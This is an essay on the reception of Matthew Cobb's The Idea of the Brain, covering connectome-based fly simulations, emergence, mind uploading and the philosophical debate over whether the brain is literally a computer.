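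The mapping of mammalian brains is much less advanced. According to Quanta Magazine, the MICrONS project has reconstructed one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contains thousands of cells. Marsh puts the whole mouse brain at 75 million cells.

### What a wiring map can predict

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female fly's map into a working simulation. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, whose voltage $v_i$ changes according to

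$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}$$

Here $g_i$ is the recent input to neuron $i$, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and $T$ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest. When another neuron fires, each synapse it makes onto neuron $i$ raises $g_i$ by 0.275 millivolts if it is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if it is inhibitory, and the effect then fades. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The 0.275 was the only number the researchers adjusted themselves. The other values came from the map, from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, and from earlier studies.

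Switching on the simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons made the motor neuron that helps to extend its feeding tube fire every time. When the strengths of the connections were shuffled at random, it fired in only one of 100 runs. Of 164 predictions tested on real flies, 91% were right. This slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because many of the tests involved neurons that did nothing in either case. Without those tests, the figure was 84%. The model also unexpectedly predicted that certain taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction, would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this.

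These results are a reason not to generalize too far from the lobster research. Shiu and colleagues did predict the effects of changing one component. They identified six types of neuron that a fly should need to respond to water, and silencing five of them in real flies reduced the response.

Shiu and colleagues' model has no hunger, hormones or background activity. It did badly with neurons that inhibit others, because a brain that is silent at rest gives them nothing to inhibit. It also did badly with a neuron that appears to work through slow-acting chemicals. Shiu and colleagues themselves cite the crustacean stomach circuit as evidence that wiring limits the possible explanations without settling which is right.

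A brain also needs a body. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of it walking, grooming and feeding in a virtual world. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest result. The team combined Shiu's model with an existing virtual body, chose by hand how brain signals should affect movement, and used controllers it had trained to imitate real flies for the walking. Vision had little effect on behaviour, and learning was largely missing. Shiu, who now works at Eon, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

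Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that a simulated fly's walking is little evidence that its connectome is responsible. They connected the 302-neuron wiring of a nematode worm to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The virtual fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. Only the translator learned, so a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's. Anyone who claims that a connectome produces a behaviour therefore needs to show that the wrong connectome does not, as Shiu and colleagues did by shuffling theirs.

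Many people ignored this lesson after Berg and colleagues released the male fly's map, and posted videos of fly brains playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one music track and could not play others. He points out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their strength or speed.

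A group at the Janelia research campus in Virginia has modelled the connection between brain and body more carefully. Xu Yue (许悦, 2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, describes the model, which the group presented in November 2026. The researchers linked each of a fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a set of steering neurons became active in a pattern similar to that in live flies.

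This supports Cobb's and Buzsáki's emphasis on the body, as does a map of the fly's whole nervous system published in June 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map challenges the idea that one central system controls behaviour.

Researchers have made more progress with small brains than Cobb's lobster example suggests, mainly on short routes from sensation to movement. Cobb's claim about concepts has held up better. The neurons in Shiu's model add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, much like those of McCulloch and Pitts. Cobb called McCulloch and Pitts's framework "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine. Shiu's model supports his objection to the framework's wiring, since its crude neurons worked only with the right connections and not with shuffled ones.

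### Emergence

Emergence is the appearance in a whole system of properties that its parts lack. Cobb distinguishes weak emergence, in which the behaviour of the parts explains that of the whole, from strong emergence, in which it cannot. A shoal of fish swerving away from a shark is an example of weak emergence, because the shoal's movement is explained by each fish reacting to its neighbours or to the shark. Cobb writes that weak emergence cannot explain even the simplest nervous systems, so neuroscientists resort to strong emergence.

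Cobb knows that appealing to emergence is uncomfortable. The psychologist Richard Gregory argued in 1981 that people appeal to emergence when they lack a theory, and called such explanations "bogus". More recent critics complain that strong emergence offers no causal mechanism. Cobb replies that emergence is often the only explanation available, and compares the brain to deep learning programs, whose abilities even their designers cannot explain.

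Gregory's argument is more convincing. A deep learning program consists entirely of calculations that anyone can inspect, so its abilities come from its parts, even if nobody can yet say how. Similarly, Jonas and Kording's methods could not explain a chip that electrical engineers can explain. Cobb's evidence shows that neuroscientists lack an explanation, but he treats this as if it meant that no explanation in terms of neurons were possible. Shiu's model provides a partial explanation of this kind for a fly's feeding response.

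### Uploading and conscious machines

Some researchers think of the mind as a program that could in principle run on another device. Cobb calls this wrong, "or at best hopelessly naive". He says it revives Descartes' idea of a soul separate from the body, because it treats the mind as something that floats about in the brain and could move elsewhere.

The accusation fits people who talk about moving a mind as if it were an object, but not someone who proposes to copy the physical state of every neuron, since a materialist can believe that an exact enough copy would also think. Cobb knows of this version and objects to it on practical grounds. Before anyone could upload a person, researchers would have to fully model a nervous system that can hold "a single state, never mind a thought", and he thinks that is so far off that uploading is a fantasy for now. The virtual flies of 2026 support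 his view, as they lack most of what would make one fly different from another.

Cobb takes a similar view of conscious machines. If mind is a product of matter, people must in principle be able to build a conscious machine. But even the simplest brains are far more complex than any machine he can envisage, and he expects the "singularity", by which he means machines becoming conscious, to remain science fiction for decades or centuries.

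Marsh uses the same word for the point at which machine intelligence overtakes our own, which is a different matter. By late 2026, AI systems often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checked the proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Neither achievement shows that a machine is conscious, so Cobb's forecast still stands, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a forecast about ability.

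Cobb was just as sceptical in 2025. He told Quanta Magazine that AI systems "do not understand anything", and that even a maggot has a kind of knowledge that computers lack. The maggot learns by living in its surroundings, which is why one maggot differs from another, whereas an AI system learns mainly from patterns in its training data. Whether this difference rules out understanding depends on what the word means, and Cobb did not propose a test.

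### The list of possible futures

The last chapter ends with a long list of ways neuroscience might develop. Theorists might work out how all brains function, or connectomes might reveal principles that are now hidden. A theory might "somehow pop out" of the mass of scanning data. Studies of how other animals evolved might show that they are conscious and help to explain human brains, or computers might become conscious and provide "alarming new insight". A new framework might also come from control theory or the study of complex systems. Cobb doesn't say which he thinks most likely. After suggesting that there may be no general theory to find, he begins another sentence with "Or" and leaves it unfinished.

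## How reviewers and critics have responded, 2020 to 2026

Most reviewers liked the book very much, though several of the sharpest objections came from reviewers who recommended it. Marsh called it "an intellectual tour de force". In a passage reprinted on the review site Book Marks, James McConnachie of The Times called it "electrifyingly sceptical" and thought the half on modern science was the best part, whereas American Scientist's reviewer thought Cobb was especially strong on the history. On his blog, Why Evolution Is True, Coyne quoted praise from the psychologist Carol Tavris in the Wall Street Journal ("clear and lively") and from the neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin, who wrote in Science of an "enthralling journey". The book was also shortlisted for the Baillie Gifford Prize, a British award for non-fiction, as its publisher announced in *Matthew Cobb on the Baillie Gifford Prize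 for Non-Fiction 2020 Shortlist* (2020).

### Is the brain literally a computer?

American Scientist's reviewer holds that the brain is literally a computer, just as the heart is a pump. In the reviewer's view, the brain computes even though it isn't made of silicon and doesn't run Windows. Unless something "spooky" is going on in our heads, the reviewer argues, the brain has the same limits as any other machine on what it can compute.

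Five years before Cobb's book, the psychologist Gary Marcus made the same comparison in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (2015). He defined a computer as "a machine for processing information in lawful, systematic ways" and thought critics usually had in mind something narrower, a machine that loads a program and executes it one step at a time. He argued that modern computers have several processors and so, like brains, do many things at once. Nor does a computer have to be digital, since most early ones weren't, and nobody knows whether brains are analogue, digital or a mixture. The brain regions that regulate emotion also turn inputs into outputs, so emotion could itself be a product of computation.

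Marcus thought the idea would be useful only if it guided research. With Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean, he suggested starting from the field programmable gate array, a chip made of many small blocks that engineers can set to do different jobs at the same time. The brain might likewise have a stock of basic operations, such as storing a sequence or routing information. Researchers would first work out how neurons carry out these operations, and then how the operations combine to produce behaviour. The first step would be hard, given that Jonas and Kording's methods failed to reveal a chip's organisation even though they could observe every transistor.

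Cobb calls the comparison between brains and computers a metaphor because neurons are not switches and brains have no separate software. He also says that a brain and a computer may do the same task in different ways. Memory is an example, because a computer stores data at numbered addresses and the brain surely does not. In *Is the Brain a Computer?*, the neuroscientist Michael Halassa makes a similar point. Brain regions that help people navigate also become active when they move through memories and ideas, and Halassa takes this as a sign that the brain, unlike a laptop, stores memories as maps of associations.

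None of this conflicts with Marcus's definition of a computer, but that definition is so broad that it also covers a thermostat, which processes information in a lawful, systematic way. If the brain is a computer only in that sense, calling it one tells us very little about brains.

In 2022 Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap proposed a stricter definition of a computer: "some physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function". A function is computable if someone could work out its value by following a step-by-step procedure. A thermostat does not meet this definition, but they argue that a brain does, partly because networks of artificial neurons can approximate any function. In *Brains as Computers* (2022), Brette agrees that people should say which definition they are using, but objects to "can in theory". A large enough pile of electronic components could also compute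 any computable function if somebody wired it correctly, and nobody calls the pile a computer. For Brette, a computer is something a user can program.

| What "computer" means | Is the brain one? | What else qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| A digital machine that runs separate software | No | Laptops and phones |
| Anything a user can program (Brette) | No | Analogue and quantum computers too |
| Machinery that could in theory compute any computable function (Richards and Lillicrap) | Yes, they argue | A pile of components, Brette objects |
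| A machine that processes information lawfully (Marcus) | Yes | Thermostats |

American Scientist's reviewer and Cobb are therefore mostly arguing about different claims. Cobb denies that the brain is a computer in the sense of the first row, and the reviewer never said that it was. Richards and Lillicrap concluded that the whole debate is semantic. *The brain-computer analogy* (Matassi and Martinez, 2023), a survey of a journal's special issue on the subject, reports that all the issue's contributors treated the meaning of words as a crucial concern.

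I don't think the dispute is only about words, though. Brette's planets show why.

On Brette's view, a program that simulates a brain is no evidence that the brain runs a program. The planets move according to laws, and a computer can predict where they will be, but they don't carry out a list of operations to get there. Brette says the same of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 for the electrical pulse in a neuron. A computer solves the equations in small steps, but the neuron's membrane changes without carrying out those steps.

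Defenders of the literal view can reply that analogue computers don't take steps either. An engineer can build a circuit whose voltage rises and falls as a weight on a spring does, and read the weight's position off a dial. The circuit counts as a computer because its voltage stands for the position of the weight. Brette quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of this test, "there is no computation without representation". Brette doubts that neural activity represents things in the required sense. Cobb, however, accepts that brains represent the world, so by Fodor's test he has already granted much of what American Scientist's reviewer wants.

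### Do discarded metaphors count against the current one?

Both sides tell the history in much the same way. Marcus begins with Descartes' hydraulic pump, Freud's steam engine and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram's comparison of the brain to a hologram. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Simon, who also defends the computational view, asks whether it will one day look as quaint as hydraulics does now. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Quanta Magazine that people have "always" compared brains to the most advanced machinery.

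Intelligent people found each earlier comparison convincing, yet each turned out to be wrong or badly incomplete. The argument from this history is that people today should expect the same of theirs. Philosophers of science call a similar argument about scientific theories the pessimistic induction.

One weakness of the list is that it includes only comparisons that failed. Comparing the heart to a pump worked so well that people no longer think of it as a metaphor. The idea of electricity came into physiology from laboratory machines, and nerves do use it. Since some comparisons with technology succeed, a list of discarded ones cannot show whether comparing the brain to a computer will fail too.

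Another reply is that computation is a mathematical idea and not just a machine. Alan Turing defined it in 1936, when a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations and no one had built a general-purpose electronic one. Hydraulic theories needed a fluid in the nerves, and Swammerdam could look for it, but a computation can run on silicon, gears or paper, so finding that brains are wet and slow does not refute the claim that they compute.

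This reply explains why the computer metaphor might outlast today's computers, but it doesn't show that brains compute. A theory that fits any material is also harder to test than one about fluid in a pipe. Brette adds that the mind looks familiar when described in computer terms partly because engineers borrowed those terms from descriptions of the mind. Computer "memory" was named after human memory, so using it to explain human memory can be circular.

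Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have a case against the computational view that does not depend on history. In Simon's reconstruction, it goes as follows:

1. Some complex systems are impossible to model well enough on a computer to make reliable predictions.
2. People cope with the world.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling some of those systems.
4. So brains are not computers.

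Simon rejects the argument. Its third premise looks the weakest, because coping often takes feedback rather than an accurate model. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting the weather, and a robot can cross rough ground by constantly correcting its balance.

### Too little mathematics and too many names

The American Scientist reviewer's "one serious complaint" is that Cobb avoids mathematics. Cobb mentions sparse coding (representing something with only a few active neurons), low-dimensional manifolds (patterns that let a few numbers describe the activity of many neurons) and Bayesian statistics, but does not explain them adequately, and sometimes admits that he does not fully understand them. Marsh found a similar admission reassuring because it showed that he was not alone in failing to understand integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness.

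The omission matters because some of the best evidence for the computational view is mathematical. Bayesian theories, for example, treat perception as a calculation of probabilities. Suppose a mouse hears a rustle. A cat is nearby on one night in ten, and the mouse hears a rustle on 80% of nights with a cat and 20% of nights without one. The chance that the rustle means a cat is

$$P(\text{cat} \mid \text{rustle}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

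If mice grew more cautious in proportion to this number, the equation would predict their behaviour without reference to transistors or software. That would not prove that their neurons multiply probabilities, because a cruder rule might give similar results. Cobb's readers get little chance to assess this kind of theory, so they encounter the computer metaphor mainly as a comparison with hardware.

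The same reviewer counted 551 people in the index, or less than a page each. Besides Cajal and Golgi, the account of the neuron doctrine includes the men who named the dendrite, the axon and the neuron, and even the polar explorer Fridtjof Nansen. Marsh, however, praised Cobb for "resurrecting many forgotten names". Including so many people serves Cobb's purpose by showing how many contributed to ideas usually credited to one famous person, but it leaves less room for explanation.

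### What causes consciousness, and what it is

Steven Poole called the book "rich and fascinating" in the Guardian (quoted on Barnes & Noble's page for the book). He also accused Cobb of confusing the claim that brain states cause conscious states with the claim that the two are identical. For example, lightning causes thunder, which is a separate event, but lightning is identical to an electrical discharge.

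Cobb's wording does allow two readings. He seems to equate the mind with brain activity when he writes that there are only neurons, their connections and the chemicals that move among them, but his references to consciousness emerging from the brain suggest that the brain produces it.

Poole's label for the second claim, eliminative materialism, is misleading. Philosophers normally use that name for the view that some familiar mental states, such as beliefs, do not exist. The claim that mental states are brain states is called the identity theory, and its supporters think pain is real. Cobb is not an eliminativist about consciousness, because he predicts that its mystery "will eventually be solved".

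Cobb's criticism of the computer metaphor holds either way. The distinction matters more for his use of strong emergence, because it is hard to see how consciousness could be both identical to brain activity and impossible to explain from it. Marsh commended Cobb for avoiding philosophers' "verbal games", but a little more philosophy would have helped his discussion of emergence.

### Whose metaphors, and what they are for

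In Nature's *Neuroscience needs some new ideas*, the historian Stephen Casper called *The Idea of the Brain* "a very good book" that could have done more about "the straight, white, wealthy, Western, non-disabled, male perspective" in science. He hoped readers would ask where metaphors come from and which assumptions they carry. Cobb had set out to trace ideas and experiments rather than the social history of laboratories, which partly answers the criticism. But Casper's question still applies to Cobb's own examples, such as the Victorians who compared the nervous system to the telegraph and put London in the place of the brain, where someone at the other end of the line might have chosen a different metaphor.

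Henry Cowles, a historian at the University of Michigan, argues in the Los Angeles Review of Books that metaphors "have a politics". When people describe cancer as a war, patients become soldiers, and their recovery can seem to depend on how bravely they fight. In neuroscience, metaphors influence who gets funding. The American BRAIN Initiative of 2013 made "brain mapping" a priority, and Cowles thinks the choice to study thinking as computing rather than feeling is also political.

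Cowles reads Cobb as proposing to drop metaphors and start again with the fruit fly, which overstates Cobb's position. He doubts that this would be enough, because studying the brain gives only part of the answer to someone who wants to understand anxiety. He wants neuroscientists to look at history, culture and politics as well. O'Mara draws almost the opposite lesson from the book. He wants researchers to put aside handy analogies and compare real brains, both human and animal.

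O'Mara and Cowles are partly answering different questions. O'Mara's advice suits someone who wants to know how a nervous system works. The fly maps have since shown how much direct study can reveal about feeding and walking, but they have not explained anxiety in people. The neuroscientist Francesco Battaglia has a similar worry about his own field, writing in *Why the brain is not a computer* that it is often unclear how experimental results help to explain behaviour or mental health. Cowles is also right that somebody has to choose what to fund. Marsh reports that an early map of part of a fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons, cost $40 million and took 12 years.

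### The computer dispute from 2024 to 2026

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, began her career building computational models of cells in the visual system. Her book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) is about how neuroscientists simplify. In the notes to *Why the brain is not a computer*, an interview with her, Cooperrider (2026) lists three of their strategies: analogy, mathematics and reductionism (explaining a whole by its parts). Comparing the brain to a computer is one such analogy, and it helps partly because it leaves so much out.

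Mazviita Chirimuuta suggests that scientists often develop a new framework to explain what did not fit the old one, according to a review of her book *The Brain Abstracted*. Cobb's history contains a good example, the move from comparing the brain to a telegraph to comparing it to a more flexible telephone exchange. Chirimuuta's idea means that researchers can study where brains and computers differ instead of waiting for a new machine.

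Brette is more hostile to the metaphor in *The Brain, In Theory* (2026). In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, he asks who could program a brain. If the program is the strength of the synapses, he argues, someone or something must be able to set those strengths at will to suit a goal. Evolution cannot, because the genome contains no map of the synapses and natural selection has no goals. Learning cannot either, because it follows rules of its own, and a cat cannot program itself to play chess. McCulloch and Pitts's network can compute any logical function only because the modeler chooses the connections.

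Brette concludes that neither a brain nor a person can literally be a computer. The claim about people is hard to reconcile with his 2022 article, where he allowed that an educated person following instructions for multiplication might "literally and trivially" be one. His argument also leaves open whether brains compute, since a machine built for one task can still compute. A mechanical tide predictor computes the height of the sea, though its user cannot reprogram it to play chess. Brette recognises that people usually argue about whether brains compute, and in *Brains beyond computers* (2026), the summary of a talk, he says that computation, information and prediction are all poorly suited to studying living things, which is further than Cobb goes.

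In *大脑是不是一台计算机？*, a Chinese article on the book's reception, Wang Xie (王榭, 2026) reports that the philosopher Tim Crane found Brette's case against the literal view powerful. Gomez-Marin, who had reviewed Cobb for Science, reviewed Brette for Nature and welcomed his attack on rigid theories. Wang's own reservation is that the argument is mostly theoretical. Brette does run experiments on single-celled organisms, which have no neurons but still avoid harm and change their behaviour with experience. These experiments show that behaviour doesn't require a neural network, but not that neural networks, or even the single cells, fail to compute.

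In a 2022 article, Brette cites *The Idea of the Brain* for the point that metaphors have shaped neuroscience. But he published his criticism of neural coding before Cobb's book appeared, and Cobb drew on it. *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy* (Matassi, Mishra and Martinez, 2023) introduced a special issue to which Cobb, Brette and Chirimuuta all contributed.

The argument was still going in December 2026. Nima Dehghani had appeared on the podcast Brain Inspired in November to discuss how physical systems such as brains can compute (The Transmitter, *What makes computation possible in brains?*, 2026). On 2 December, in the episode *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), its host, Paul Middlebrooks, brought together the psychologist Luiz Pessoa, the computational neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela to debate whether scientists should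 describe brain activity as computation.

Favela and Pitkow had approached the subject differently before. In Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues (2022), Favela and ten co-authors credited the computer metaphor with giving the study of mind "a material basis for empirical science" before turning to its problems. Pitkow studies how evolution's messy constraints shape the brain's algorithms. In Middlebrooks (2025), *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains*, he said he hoped to find principles behind the mess, because "the only things that are understandable are the principles". Cobb's list of possible futures includes the possibility that no such principles exist.
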